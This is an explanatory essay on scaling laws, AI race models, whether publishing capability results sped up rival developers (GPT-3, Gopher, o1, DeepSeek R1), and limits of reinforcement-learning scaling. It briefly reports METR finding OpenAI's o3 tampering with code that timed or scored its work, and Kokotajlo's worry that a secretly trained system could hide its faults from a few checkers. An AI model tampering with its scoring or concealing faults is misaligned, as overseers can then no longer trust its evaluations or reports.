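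The critic was closer to the truth about training. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason from rewards for correct answers. Its written reasoning mixed languages and was hard to read. A month later OpenAI released Deep Research, a web-research agent that OpenAI said it had trained with end-to-end reinforcement learning on hard browsing tasks. By 2026 leading developers routinely trained agents with large amounts of reinforcement learning.

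Christiano also thought that agents might become as useful as people before they showed any serious reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing the task as intended. In 2025, METR found OpenAI's o3 model tampering with the code that timed or scored its work. But Christiano was right about written-out reasoning and tools, which are central to the agents of 2026.

This removes much of the extra safety Christiano hoped to gain from faster progress on agents. It only slightly weakens the case for publishing test results, which depends on people underestimating what models can do. Even the critic thought sharing such information was probably good overall.

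### A poll of safety researchers

In September 2023 an official at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, asked 47 senior people in the field whether it would be good to fund better measurements of what language-model agents can do. She expected the work to bring superhuman AI closer but thought the benefits were worth it. She ran the poll to check that she wasn't making a mistake philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. When any one of many people can act alone, the most optimistic may go ahead even if the others are right to hold back.

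Of the 30 people who replied, 25 were positive or leaned positive, one leaned negative, and four didn't know. They were less favourable at first, when 16 liked the plan and 11 felt torn. Of the eight who let her publish their overall answers, two were positive, five leaned positive, and one didn't know.

The official chose whom to ask, and the poll was not anonymous. She had a lot of influence over grants in the field, and she opened her message by saying she wanted to launch the programme. She is married to Christiano, although ARC Evals could not apply for the money. People who disliked the idea may have been less willing to reply. Even if all 17 who didn't reply were opposed, 25 of the 47 people asked would still be in favour, a narrow majority, but that doesn't account for pressure on those who answered, or for opponents she may not have asked.

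One of the four undecided respondents worried that tests might give a false sense of security, and saw no workable plan for responding when tests found dangerous abilities. This is a problem for Christiano's argument, because much of the benefit he expects depends on governments and laboratories acting on what they learn.

### What rivals learn about each other

Published results also tell rival developers where they stand. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model a race between two states to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Each state has a research capability, x, which it can't change, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety costs speed, so a state's performance is k = x − s. The chance that state 1 wins is

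exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂))

The winner then uses the technology, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for both states. The race's decisiveness, m, is how strongly a lead in performance determines who wins. At m = 0 each state is equally likely to win, and as m grows the better performer's chance of winning approaches 1.

A safe victory is worth 1 and a disaster is worth 0. A safe victory by the rival is worth 1 − η, where η stands for enmity. Suppose that η is 0.9 and that two equally capable states both choose full safety. Each can expect 0.55. If one of them accepts a 10 percent risk of disaster in order to go faster, its prospects depend on m:

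| Decisiveness (m) | Its chance of winning | Its expected payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 52% | 0.52 |
| 6 | 65% | 0.62 |
| 50 | 99% | 0.89 |

States have a reason to cut safety at m = 6 but not at m = 1. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider what happens when the states learn each other's capabilities. They compete less if they discover that they are far apart, but cut safety to get ahead if they discover that they are close. When the race is perfectly decisive, a leader with a lead of Δ chooses a safety level of Δ/η, up to a maximum of 1. If η is 0.9, a lead of 0.45 gives a safety level of 0.5, while a lead of 0.09 gives a safety level of 0.1, which means a 90 percent chance of disaster.

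In the example Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, private information is more dangerous until m reaches 6, and public information is more dangerous above that. In a plain-language summary, they conclude that revealing capabilities is hazardous only in highly decisive races. Another result complicates the case for openness, because the states are at least as safe when none knows even its own capabilities as when each knows only its own. Real developers, though, can hardly avoid knowing something about their own work.

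The paper illustrates the model with Cold War cases. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4, so better information might have prevented that race. In the satellite race, information had the opposite effect. The launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, showed the Americans that they were slightly behind, and they hurried to launch their own. These cases fit the model, but the researchers chose them as illustrations, so they aren't a test of it.

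A scaling law may affect decisiveness itself. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness (m) to be high when researchers can see clearly how effort turns into results, and give the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the US government could forecast how long a bomb would take, and it greatly increased spending.

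A scaling law gives developers a similar forecast. The model treats m as fixed, so it can't represent a publication that changes m. By its logic, though, rivals learn who is ahead from a published test score, which may be good or bad, while a published scaling law makes the race look more decisive, which usually raises the risk. The effect may be weak, because a forecast of loss doesn't show who will reach a particular ability first. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on any one model, including theirs.

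Hidden progress can also undermine an agreement to slow down. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when two profit-seeking firms would do this without government intervention. In their model, a safety threshold rises at a steady rate, and both firms risk losing all future profits whenever the leading AI system is above it. Each firm can keep pace with the threshold or race ahead. The threat that a rival will notice and race too deters each firm from racing. But a firm whose progress stays hidden until deployment can build a lead before its rival notices.

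Their formulas show how this changes the incentive. Suppose the threshold rises half as fast as a racing firm can develop, and the values for danger and profits are moderate (a constant hazard of 0.9, a discount rate of 3, and profits that rise at rate 2 with a firm's own progress and fall at rate 1 with its rival's). Keeping to the slowdown is then worth 0.400 to each firm. Breaking it is worth 0.345 if the rival notices at once and up to 0.417 if the rival never notices, so cheating pays only when the delay is long enough.

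The delay matters in this way only when the danger is moderate. If the danger is low, firms race however open they are, and if it is high enough, a slowdown can hold even with long delays. Both firms could still race whatever the delay, so openness makes a slowdown easier to sustain but doesn't guarantee one. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that independent evaluators such as METR could work inside the companies and report the companies' progress before deployment.

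Openness may also increase risk in a way that neither model captures well. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants in a simulated race turned to unsafe development when they fell behind, even if they were not generally inclined to take risks. It suggests transparency as one remedy, but when a leader announces its results, the other developers learn that they are behind. In Emery-Xu's model, a wide and public gap makes both sides more careful, while the experiment suggests that some developers who are behind will take more risks.

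### Training in secret

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who founded the AI Futures Project, used to think openness was bad because it would lead to an intense race that someone who cut corners on safety might win. He explains why he changed his mind in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (April 2025). He uses "AGI" to mean an AI system at least as good as the best people at every cognitive task.

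His main worry is that too few people would check such a system. He guessed that companies already waited three to nine months to announce a new ability after it first appeared internally. He expected them to keep AGI secret for longer, fearing public anger, competitors and a government shutdown, while they used it to build more powerful successors. Only a few dozen people would then be responsible for checking whether the system was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. A system that concealed its faults might get past them. If the system worked as intended, the same few people would hold unprecedented power.

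Kokotajlo now thinks that rivals will race about as hard as they can whether or not anyone announces anything. He also doubts that secrecy would work against the most important rivals. The Manhattan Project stayed secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union, and he expects that China would likewise find out about an American AGI project. Secrecy would then mainly keep information from the American public and outside scientists.

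Once a company's models reach certain scores, he wants it to publish its best internal results and give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to its internal models. He also wants it to publish its reasons for thinking that it isn't endangering people, and to let its employees criticise those reasons openly. He doesn't want companies to let everyone download their models. He claims that these measures would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the problem. That is a guess, but 10,000 researchers are 200 times as many as 50 insiders. Most of the outsiders would know much less about the system.

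A critic in the comments pointed out that American companies probably don't spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project, so they could learn a lot from these disclosures. Internal test results can show which research directions are working and help rivals raise money to pursue them. Rivals might also train their own models on the leading model's answers, a method called distillation. The critic worried that information would flow from careful companies to reckless ones, since companies that guard their secrets well may also spend more on safety.

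Another commenter replied that people in the industry and their investors basically know what is happening already. Outsiders don't, and they can dismiss reports as hype when there is no credible source. If so, disclosure would do little to speed up the race and would add a good deal to public understanding. How much rivals learn from a publication can be partly measured by how quickly they catch up afterward.

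The proposals also differ in how much they would reveal to rivals. Publishing test scores would reveal little about how to train a model. Giving 10,000 people access would reveal more, though companies could limit how much each researcher uses the model and have people audit a sample of the conversations. A scaling curve for a new training method might be more useful to a rival than either, but nothing on Kokotajlo's list requires a company to publish one.

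## How much did publication speed up other developers?

It is much harder to measure how much a publication sped up a rival than how long the rival took to catch up, because the speed-up depends on what the rival would have done otherwise. Suppose a laboratory announces a model in May and a rival matches it seven months later, in December. If the rival would have finished in December anyway, the announcement didn't speed it up at all. If it had no such plans until it saw the announcement, the speed-up could be years.

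In 2022 Ben Cottier tried to estimate both quantities for GPT-3 in *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, published by the think tank Rethink Priorities. Diffusion here means the spread of models, code, data and insights from one developer to others. Cottier studied nine models in detail, including GPT-3. Seven met his definition of a GPT-3-like model, which requires at least 10²³ FLOP of training compute. The other two, EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B and the Chinese model PanGu-alpha, came from projects that seem to have aimed for a GPT-3-like model but fallen short.

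He spent about 500 hours on the project, working mostly from public documents. He also interviewed or emailed about 30 people, roughly 17 of whom had worked on large language models. He warns that many of his figures are uncertain by a factor of ten and that many of his conclusions rest on argument and intuition.

### What held imitators back

DeepMind finished training Gopher, which was better than GPT-3, in December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. The South Korean company Naver was the first to announce a comparable model, HyperCLOVA, about a year after the paper. Cottier counts nine GPT-3-like models built before Meta released OPT-175B in May 2022. All nine differed from GPT-3 in some way, such as size or main language. OPT-175B was the first successful attempt to deliberately copy GPT-3, and it came two years after the paper.

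It is doubtful whether even OPT-175B matched GPT-3. It scored about 2 percent lower on average across 14 tests, which only just met Cottier's standard for a match. In January 2023 he added a note that OPT-175B was very likely significantly worse than GPT-3 overall.

He thinks the cost of compute held imitators back the most. His estimates, with the ranges that he is 90 percent sure contain the true figure, are:

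| | GPT-3 (2020) | OPT-175B (2022) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million (5 to 33) | $1.7 million (1.5 to 2.3) |
| All compute, including trials | $49 million (15 to 130) | $6 million (4 to 10) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Much of the fall in price came from newer chips, which could be up to six times as efficient for this work. Cottier estimates that compute for a typical project of this kind cost 16 times as much as salaries, with a range of 3 to 81 times.

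The next obstacle was expertise, especially in making many chips work together. Cottier estimates that a core team needed at least two years of combined experience with models of a billion parameters or more. EleutherAI ran into both problems. Google gave it some free computing time, which wasn't enough. CoreWeave, a cloud company, then gave it more in order to test its own machines, and the group reached 20 billion parameters. Sid Black, one of the main contributors, thought there was a 40 to 50 percent chance that the group had the skill to build a full-sized copy and lacked only the chips. Cottier thought this was overconfident but still put the chance above 20 percent.

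Copying GPT-2 had been much easier. Shevlane describes how Connor Leahy, then an undergraduate in Germany, tried it in 2019 with about 200 hours of work and roughly $43,000 of computing time that Google gave him. Leahy had never used the necessary software or hardware. He said OpenAI's published code was "basically 80% of what you need". His copy was much worse than the original, and he decided not to release it. Two graduate students at Brown University released a better one that August, also using free computing time from Google. One of them told Shevlane that Google wanted to advertise its chips.

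GPT-3 needed about 100 times as much compute as GPT-2. OpenAI published the method for both, so the comparison suggests that publishing a method helps other developers reproduce a model quickly only if they can afford the compute.

Cottier also ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the biggest help to imitators, followed by donated compute and then free software for training large models. Meta, EleutherAI and the Israeli company AI21 Labs, for example, all used Megatron-LM, a package published by Nvidia. In what Cottier calls a diffusion cascade, each published tool, data set or small model makes the next large model easier to build, even if the original stays private. But many individual effects are small. He estimates that publishing a model's training settings saves a copier about 8 percent of the total compute. He thinks that if OpenAI had also published its training code, EleutherAI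 would have finished two months sooner and Meta two weeks sooner.

None of this mattered much to Google or DeepMind, which already had the chips, engineers and data. In Cottier's view, they lacked only the insight that models like GPT-3 were so useful and improved so predictably with scale. If he is right, these two companies are the best place to look for the effect of publishing a scaling law, because publication gave them the insight they lacked.

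### How early was GPT-3?

Cottier estimates that if OpenAI had not published, someone else would have taken six months to either build a model with GPT-3's abilities or discover the scaling laws behind it. His 90 percent interval runs from 1 to 18 months. He also estimates that knowing about GPT-3 sped up DeepMind's and Google's work on scaling by six months, with the same interval. He took the first figure from the second, so they are not separate findings.

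The second figure started from another estimate, that GPT-3 came 11 months earlier than experts would have expected, with an interval of 5 to 17 months. He reached it by averaging the results of three methods:

| Method | Months early | Weight | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average trend in training compute | 25 | 0.3 | 7.5 |
| Upper range of the same trend | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| One researcher's opinion | 12 | 0.2 | 2.4 |
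| Total | | 1.0 | 10.9 |

For the top row, Cottier drew trend lines through the training compute of earlier models and extended them until they reached GPT-3's level. Five versions of the line gave 9, 17, 22, 33 and 75 months, and he again took a weighted average, which came to 25 months. The 75-month estimate contributes 7.5 of those months, even though he gave it a weight of only 0.1 and thought its data looked very noisy. Without it, the top row would fall to about 19 months and the final answer to about 9.

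A trend line describes a typical model, and GPT-3 was the most expensive model of its day. Cottier noticed that models using about ten times the typical compute were common, so for the second row he estimated when the trend would reach a tenth of GPT-3's compute. His estimate was late July 2020, two months after the paper, which taken alone implies that GPT-3 was hardly early. He thought this estimate came closest to what he wanted to know and gave it half the weight.

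The third row comes from a remark by an unnamed researcher who had trained language models at an AI safety laboratory. The researcher thought GPT-3 had probably pushed other laboratories towards scaling "about a year earlier" than otherwise. Cottier uses this opinion about GPT-3's influence as evidence about when such a model was due.

The interval is probably too narrow as well. Cottier gave each row a margin of 10 months either way, which is the standard deviation of the trend-line results without the 75-month one. If errors follow a bell curve, that margin contains the true value about 68 percent of the time, and a 90 percent margin would be about 16 months. Cottier then combined the rows, which reduced the margin to 6 months, but this is valid only if their errors are unrelated. The first two rows use the same data, and Cottier himself says the interval should probably be wider. If all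 the errors were in the same direction, even his 10-month margins would give a range of 1 to 21 months.

### Six months at DeepMind and Google

Cottier used his judgement to lower his estimate from 11 months to 6, for two reasons. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer who had worked with large language models, told him that GPT-3 was impressive as engineering but not surprising. He also thought that the compute trends did not fully reflect the interest in language models that had been growing at the leading laboratories since 2018. He widened the interval because he knew almost nothing about what the two companies had been planning.

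The best evidence about those plans comes from Geoffrey Irving, the last author listed on the Gopher paper, who had moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019. Irving told Cottier that people who later worked on Gopher had started scaling up language models for safety research soon after he arrived, and that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". DeepMind's effort therefore seems to have begun before the GPT-3 paper came out, and perhaps before the scaling-laws paper of January 2020, and to have gained more support inside the company after GPT-3.

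Irving didn't make clear whether "GPT-3" meant private knowledge of the model, the paper, the publicity that summer or some mixture of these, and Cottier could not separate them either. Cottier ranks publicity as the biggest accelerant, but this is weakly supported for the leading companies, and he admits to being very uncertain whether it influenced their decisions. The distinction matters a lot to anyone deciding what to withhold. If DeepMind's managers acted on what they had heard privately, keeping the paper secret would have changed little, but Leahy's complaint about its publication has some merit if they acted on the paper itself.

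The timing of later models is a better argument that publication had some effect. After the scaling-laws paper, a developer that already had models the size of GPT-2 would have had just about enough time to build something like GPT-3 before OpenAI announced it, but nobody is known to have done so. Nobody announced such a model in the following year either, and then many appeared. Cottier thinks a year is more than enough time for such a project, so most of these projects probably started after GPT-3. But cheaper chips would have led to some of these models anyway, and at least one developer, the maker of Gopher, was further along than the announcements suggested.

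Training compute grows about fivefold a year, so a six-month speed-up corresponds to about 2.2 times as much compute. The ends of Cottier's interval, 1 month and 18 months, correspond to factors of 1.1 and 11, so the speed-up could have been trivial or about as large as the step from GPT-3 to PaLM. The estimate covers only work on scaling at two companies. Bringing that work forward by six months in 2020 doesn't necessarily bring later systems forward as much, because the companies may run short of chips or money sooner.

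### The papers that waited

OpenAI and DeepMind both delayed publishing their results. Cottier's best guess is that GPT-3 finished training in October 2019, seven months before the paper came out. He allows three months for testing the model and writing the paper, which implies a delay of about four months. DeepMind published the Gopher paper 12 months after training ended, a delay of about nine months by the same reasoning.

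Cottier thinks both companies were partly trying to delay wide access to a powerful model, and that both delays probably slowed other developers significantly, though he made no precise estimate of how much. The evidence of motive is better for OpenAI, because Shevlane heard about it from a member of OpenAI's staff. For Gopher, Cottier is guessing that DeepMind delayed the paper for the same reason it withheld the model, code and data, which Irving had said was to limit the spread of things that could cause harm.

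Delaying publication by four months can hold other developers back by about four months at most. The effect is smaller if they are already working on the same thing, as DeepMind apparently was, and zero if someone else publishes first. The Gopher delay also withheld less new information. GPT-3 had been famous for months by the time DeepMind could have published, so a rival would have learned mainly that DeepMind had gone further, and some details of how to train such a model.

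The delay did hide how quickly DeepMind had responded. In late October 2020, Gwern still could not find a model with even a tenth of GPT-3's parameters, and DeepMind began the main training run for Gopher in November. An outsider judging by announcements would have put DeepMind's lag at 19 months, but it was seven.

### Baidu's curves

A scaling law published in December 2017 did not set off a race, which suggests that publication alone is not enough to start one. *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) reported a large set of experiments at Baidu on how a network's error falls as its training data grows. The error followed a power law in all four areas tested: translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. Better network designs lowered the error but did not seem to change the exponent of the power law. This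 was much of what Kaplan and colleagues reported two years later, though Baidu's work concentrated on data and theirs also covered compute.

The paper had some admirers. *Deep learning scaling is predictable, empirically* (2018), a post on a computer-science blog, called it "a really wonderful study" and said it could affect some companies' strategies. The blogger had found the paper through a quarterly review of AI news by the investor Nathan Benaich. Still, no company is known to have read it and then tried to build something like GPT-3.

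Nobody seems to have documented why, but the way Baidu presented the curves is probably part of the reason. Baidu Research's article about the paper suggested using them to debug models, set accuracy targets, and decide whether to enlarge a data set or a computer system. The article also said that the curves underscored the importance of continued computational scaling. But an executive who read it would have found a useful planning tool and no particular reason to spend a hundred times more on one model.

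The economics were also less attractive. Three of Baidu's four tasks relied on examples people had labelled, transcribed or translated, so scaling up meant paying for more of them. Language models can learn from ordinary text, which is nearly free. Baidu's curves predicted lower error on tasks its networks already did. They didn't indicate that one large model might learn tasks nobody had trained it for, which is what made GPT-3 exciting, and there was no system people could try. This case fits well with Cottier's view that publicity did the most to speed up other developers.

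Baidu's own behaviour is perhaps better evidence than that of its paper's readers. Baidu was rich and had the scaling curves before anyone else. Yet its entry in Cottier's list of GPT-3-like models, ERNIE 3.0 Titan, appeared only in December 2021, four years after the paper and 19 months after GPT-3.

Some of the knowledge may have reached OpenAI without any paper. According to *Did China's Baidu discover scaling laws before OpenAI?*, Dario Amodei recalled noticing similar patterns in late 2014, while working on speech recognition at Baidu. He later joined OpenAI and co-wrote the 2020 scaling-laws paper. If his memory is right, he took first-hand knowledge of the pattern from one company to another and acted on it, while most readers of the 2017 paper did not. Withholding papers does not prevent knowledge from spreading when researchers change jobs.

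This is only one case, and 2017 differed from 2020 in other ways. Chips were slower, and the transformer was six months old. But the case counts against the idea that publishing a scaling curve is dangerous regardless of the circumstances.

### o1 and R1

In September 2024, OpenAI publicised an impressive result while hiding how it got there, roughly the opposite of what Baidu had done. It previewed o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's charts showed o1's accuracy on competition mathematics rising steadily with more reinforcement learning and more time to think, but not how much compute this took. OpenAI also kept the training method secret and showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning.

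DeepSeek released R1 four months later, in January 2025, along with its trained parameters and a paper describing the method. Fortune (2025) wrote that R1 had shocked Silicon Valley by performing about as well as the best chatbots at a fraction of their development cost. DeepSeek could have reached this performance by training R1 to imitate the output of OpenAI's models, by continuing its own research, or by taking o1 as proof that the approach was worth the money.

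That January, OpenAI said it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek later denied copying reasoning examples from OpenAI, but acknowledged that its base model had learned from web pages containing some text written by other companies' models. That text may well have improved the base model, but it is a poor explanation for the new reasoning ability, because OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning, leaving little of it to copy. In addition, R1-Zero learned from rewards for correct answers, so it didn't need worked solutions to copy.

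The evidence for independent work is stronger. In February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared, DeepSeek published the reinforcement-learning algorithm that it later used for R1, in a paper on language models for mathematics. It put a preview of a reasoning model online that November, ten weeks after o1. A team starting from nothing could hardly have got that far in ten weeks.

But o1 could still have helped DeepSeek choose which of its options to pursue. In early 2024, researchers had several ideas for making models reason better, including using a second model to grade each step and searching through many possible lines of reasoning. DeepSeek reported in its paper that it tried both without success. OpenAI's charts would have made it easier for DeepSeek to keep using its chips for long training runs, though they would not have given it a method. Irving described something similar at DeepMind,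 where work was already under way and GPT-3's published results strengthened the case for it.

Most likely, then, DeepSeek was already working on the problem and o1 encouraged it to go further. We don't know how much time this saved. Without o1, R1 might have come out in the same month or a year later, and the four-month lag is consistent with either. But the case does show that keeping the method secret gave OpenAI only about four months before a rival offered something comparable.

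DeepSeek published R1's method when it released the model, and other companies soon had similar models. In March 2025, eight weeks after R1's release, Baidu announced ERNIE X1, which according to Fortune works similarly. The release dates don't show whether Baidu learned a lot from DeepSeek's paper in that time or had begun work on its model before R1 came out.

### Four months behind

DeepSeek's model was open-weight, so anyone could download and run it. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best models overall. In July the UK AI Security Institute put the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months. This is a short time for dangerous abilities, because once an open-weight model with those abilities is released, nobody can cut off a user who misuses it.

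A short lag between developers can arise without any help from publication. Suppose that a follower gets the same chips as the leader four months later and that both improve at the same rate. The follower will stay four months behind even if the leader publishes nothing. Conversely, if every developer publishes and learns from the others, they might all reach the same abilities a year sooner while the lag stays the same. The lag therefore doesn't measure how much publication speeds up developers overall, which is the main worry about publication.

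The record since 2020 doesn't fit well with the idea that other developers keep up because of the leading companies' papers. OpenAI described GPT-3's method in detail, yet it took two years for anyone to release an approximate copy. By 2026 the lag was a few months, although OpenAI had stopped describing its methods in 2023, when it released GPT-4. These two lags don't make a trend, because the first is the time taken to copy a single model and the second comes from comparing whole groups of models. Even so, if the leading companies' papers were the main reason others kept up, one would expect the lag to have grown as those companies disclosed less.

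Knowledge still spreads when the leading developers don't publish their methods. Researchers change employers, as Irving and Amodei did. Followers can train on a leading model's answers, which requires access to the model but not to any paper. Developers of open-weight models also publish their own methods, as DeepSeek did with R1, so they can learn a good deal from each other. And the leaders still announce their results, which shows other developers what is possible.

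Cottier expected some of this in 2022, when he was 70 percent confident that the three leading developers would publish less about their language models. He was equally confident that, over the next five years, at least one developer would stay within a year of the best models and want to spread its abilities deliberately. Both forecasts look good so far. He thought the leading developers' secrecy would prompt some of the openness, since EleutherAI, Meta and the group behind a model called BLOOM had all presented their releases as giving outsiders access that companies such as OpenAI did not.

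The lag figures may also make the followers look closer than they are. A lag between public releases leaves out the time a leading company keeps a finished model to itself, which was a year for Gopher. If Kokotajlo's guess of three to nine months is right for leading companies in general, and if open-weight developers release models promptly, a public lag of four months means the followers are 7 to 13 months behind. Developers can also train models to do well on popular tests, which makes the models look more capable at other work than they are.

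To find out whether publication helps other developers stay close behind the leaders, someone would have to ask those developers when they started each project and why. Cottier was able to ask one person at DeepMind, who said that the work had already started but that GPT-3 helped.

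## Can spending, data and training methods keep the gains coming?

If the leading developers slow down, those a few months behind will soon slow down too. This could happen even if scaling laws hold perfectly, because the improvement they predict may be small enough to disappoint the people who pay for the compute. The philosopher Toby Ord makes this argument in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025).

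### Small returns from a reliable law

Ord starts with Kaplan's exponent for compute, 0.050, and defines accuracy, a, as one divided by the loss. The compute required then grows as the twentieth power of accuracy:

C = k × a²⁰

Doubling the accuracy means halving the loss, which takes a million times the compute. If data or model size is the bottleneck instead, it takes about 2,000 times the data or 8,000 times the parameters. Computer scientists seldom call a problem tractable if the resources it needs grow much faster than the cube of the desired improvement. Hoffmann's curve is even less favourable, because it flattens as the loss approaches its floor. Better algorithms may cut the compute needed for a given loss to a third each year, but the next improvement still requires multiplying that smaller amount by the same factor.

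The usual reply is that small falls in loss have made models much more useful. GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. Under Kaplan's law, each step lowers the loss by only 19 percent, yet users could easily tell the models apart. Ord accepts this in his essay for Forethought. He thinks scaling impressed people like Sutskever because there was so much room to spend more, and because a system that could replace over half of human labour would justify enormous spending. The financial return may also grow much faster than accuracy, so the profits from each model could pay for the next.

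Both sides agree about the loss, so it can't settle the dispute. The length of the tasks that models can complete is better evidence, and it supports the reply. That length grew about 180-fold in the two years to March 2026, while training compute grows about 25-fold over two years on trend. Both scale and better methods contributed to the growth in task length. But results on real jobs are weaker. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 Epoch gave six models tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its capabilities index. Models have become far more useful than the change in loss would suggest, but they have not yet replaced labour on the scale that would justify the largest budgets.

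### The plateau of 2024

In November 2024 Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to co-found a rival company, told Reuters that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. People took this seriously because he had been one of the best-known believers in scaling, but his new company had much less money than its competitors, so he stood to benefit if size mattered less. The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, Orion, improved on GPT-4 far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. OpenAI later released Orion as GPT-4.5.

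In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord*, from February 2026, Ord estimates that compute for GPT-4.5 increased only about tenfold, for which the scaling curves predict a drop in loss of 11 percent instead of 19. The model could therefore have disappointed its users and still followed the scaling law.

Sutskever was talking only about pretraining, the one stage that the laws of 2020 and 2022 cover, and he still thought it important to scale the right thing. When he spoke, OpenAI had already previewed o1, which used compute in two other ways.

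Reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check works together with inference scaling, which means letting a model think for longer when it is used. They work together because the reinforcement learning teaches the model to make good use of a long chain of reasoning. Ord compared an Anthropic model with a reasoning model probably derived from it, and found that the reasoning model gained a little at a fixed answer length and much more from reasoning about 30 times longer.

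Progress then sped up. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that its capabilities index has gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without this kind of training. Sutskever may have been right about pretraining, but anyone who concluded from his remark that AI progress was ending was mistaken.

### Ord's case against reinforcement learning

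By late 2025 Ord thought the new methods were also approaching a limit. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he compares the two lines on OpenAI's o1 chart, which shows accuracy on a competition-mathematics exam. Using 100 times more compute to think through answers raised accuracy from about 20 to 80 percent, while using 100 times more for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. Ord treats the second line as half as steep as the first, so by his estimate going from 20 to 80 percent through reinforcement learning alone would take 10,000 times the compute.

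The result is sensitive to rounding because the compute scale is logarithmic, so a small change in slope greatly changes the estimate. Without rounding the slope, the same figures imply about 4,000 times the compute. A later chart for OpenAI's o3 shows accuracy rising from about 26 to 88 percent over a 10,000-fold increase in compute, which implies about 7,000 times. All three estimates are far above 100, so Ord's comparison still holds.

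He then estimates how much more reinforcement learning it would take to match the gain from a full GPT generation, each of which used about 100 times more pretraining compute than the last. Two earlier estimates suggest that using about 1,000 times more compute to answer each question gives an equivalent gain. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten, six instead of three, its compute would have to grow a millionfold. Starting from Grok 4, he calculates that this would take five data centres the size of xAI's for every chip in xAI's data centre, and five years of the world's electricity.

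Reinforcement learning had looked cheap because developers started with so little of it. Suppose pretraining costs 100 units:

| Reinforcement learning | Total training cost | Increase over the previous row |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 101 | |
| 10 | 110 | 9% |
| 100 | 200 | 82% |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 450% |

DeepSeek's R1-Zero was near the top of this table, with 3.75 percent as much compute spent on reinforcement learning as on pretraining. A chart that xAI showed in July 2025 suggested that Grok 4 had already reached equal amounts of compute for each. Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind. He expected "another jump or two" in reasoning from 10 or 100 times more reinforcement learning, after which cheap gains of this kind would end. Developers would then have to rely on longer thinking, which costs money every time someone uses the model.

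Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that long reasoning produces much of the gain but says there is little evidence on reinforcement learning. Ord estimated slopes from a few points on charts, and OpenAI's original chart omitted the compute figures. OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was such a small part of costs. If better algorithms and better training problems have since made the slope steeper, the 10,000 figure is out of date.

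### Scaling laws for reinforcement learning

Published experiments suggest that reinforcement learning can be predictable, at least over short distances. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour) comparing methods. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of problems solved:

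R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score and A is the ceiling, the score that unlimited compute would reach. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. For the paper's best method, B was about 2. A model on that curve has made 20 percent of its possible gain at half of C_mid, 80 percent at twice C_mid, and 99 percent at ten times C_mid.

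The curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the team's largest run closely predicted its results up to 100,000. On this curve, going from 20 to 80 percent of the possible gain takes only four times the compute, far less than Ord's 10,000 times. But the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the curve's ceiling was about 61 percent on the team's own test problems, well short of a perfect score. The run was also small by commercial standards. The 200,000 chips in Grok 4's data centre would complete 100,000 GPU-hours in half an hour, though chip speeds differ.

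Developers can raise the performance ceiling. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 52 to 61 percent in an early version of the method. Longer answers also raised it, though progress was slower at first. A larger model surpassed the smaller one's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. Ord's trend describes what happens if a developer keeps spending on the same training method, but developers can also change the method or start from a better model.

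Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, tested how a better starting model affects the results of reinforcement learning. They pretrained small transformers on human chess games, then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. The loss after pretraining predicted the final puzzle scores well, and models pretrained on more games improved faster during reinforcement learning. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share of compute to spend on reinforcement learning rose from 5 percent at small budgets to 32 percent at larger ones. Longer pretraining was also linked to better results in a language model trained on mathematics. More pretraining may therefore still be worthwhile even when it brings disappointing gains on its own.

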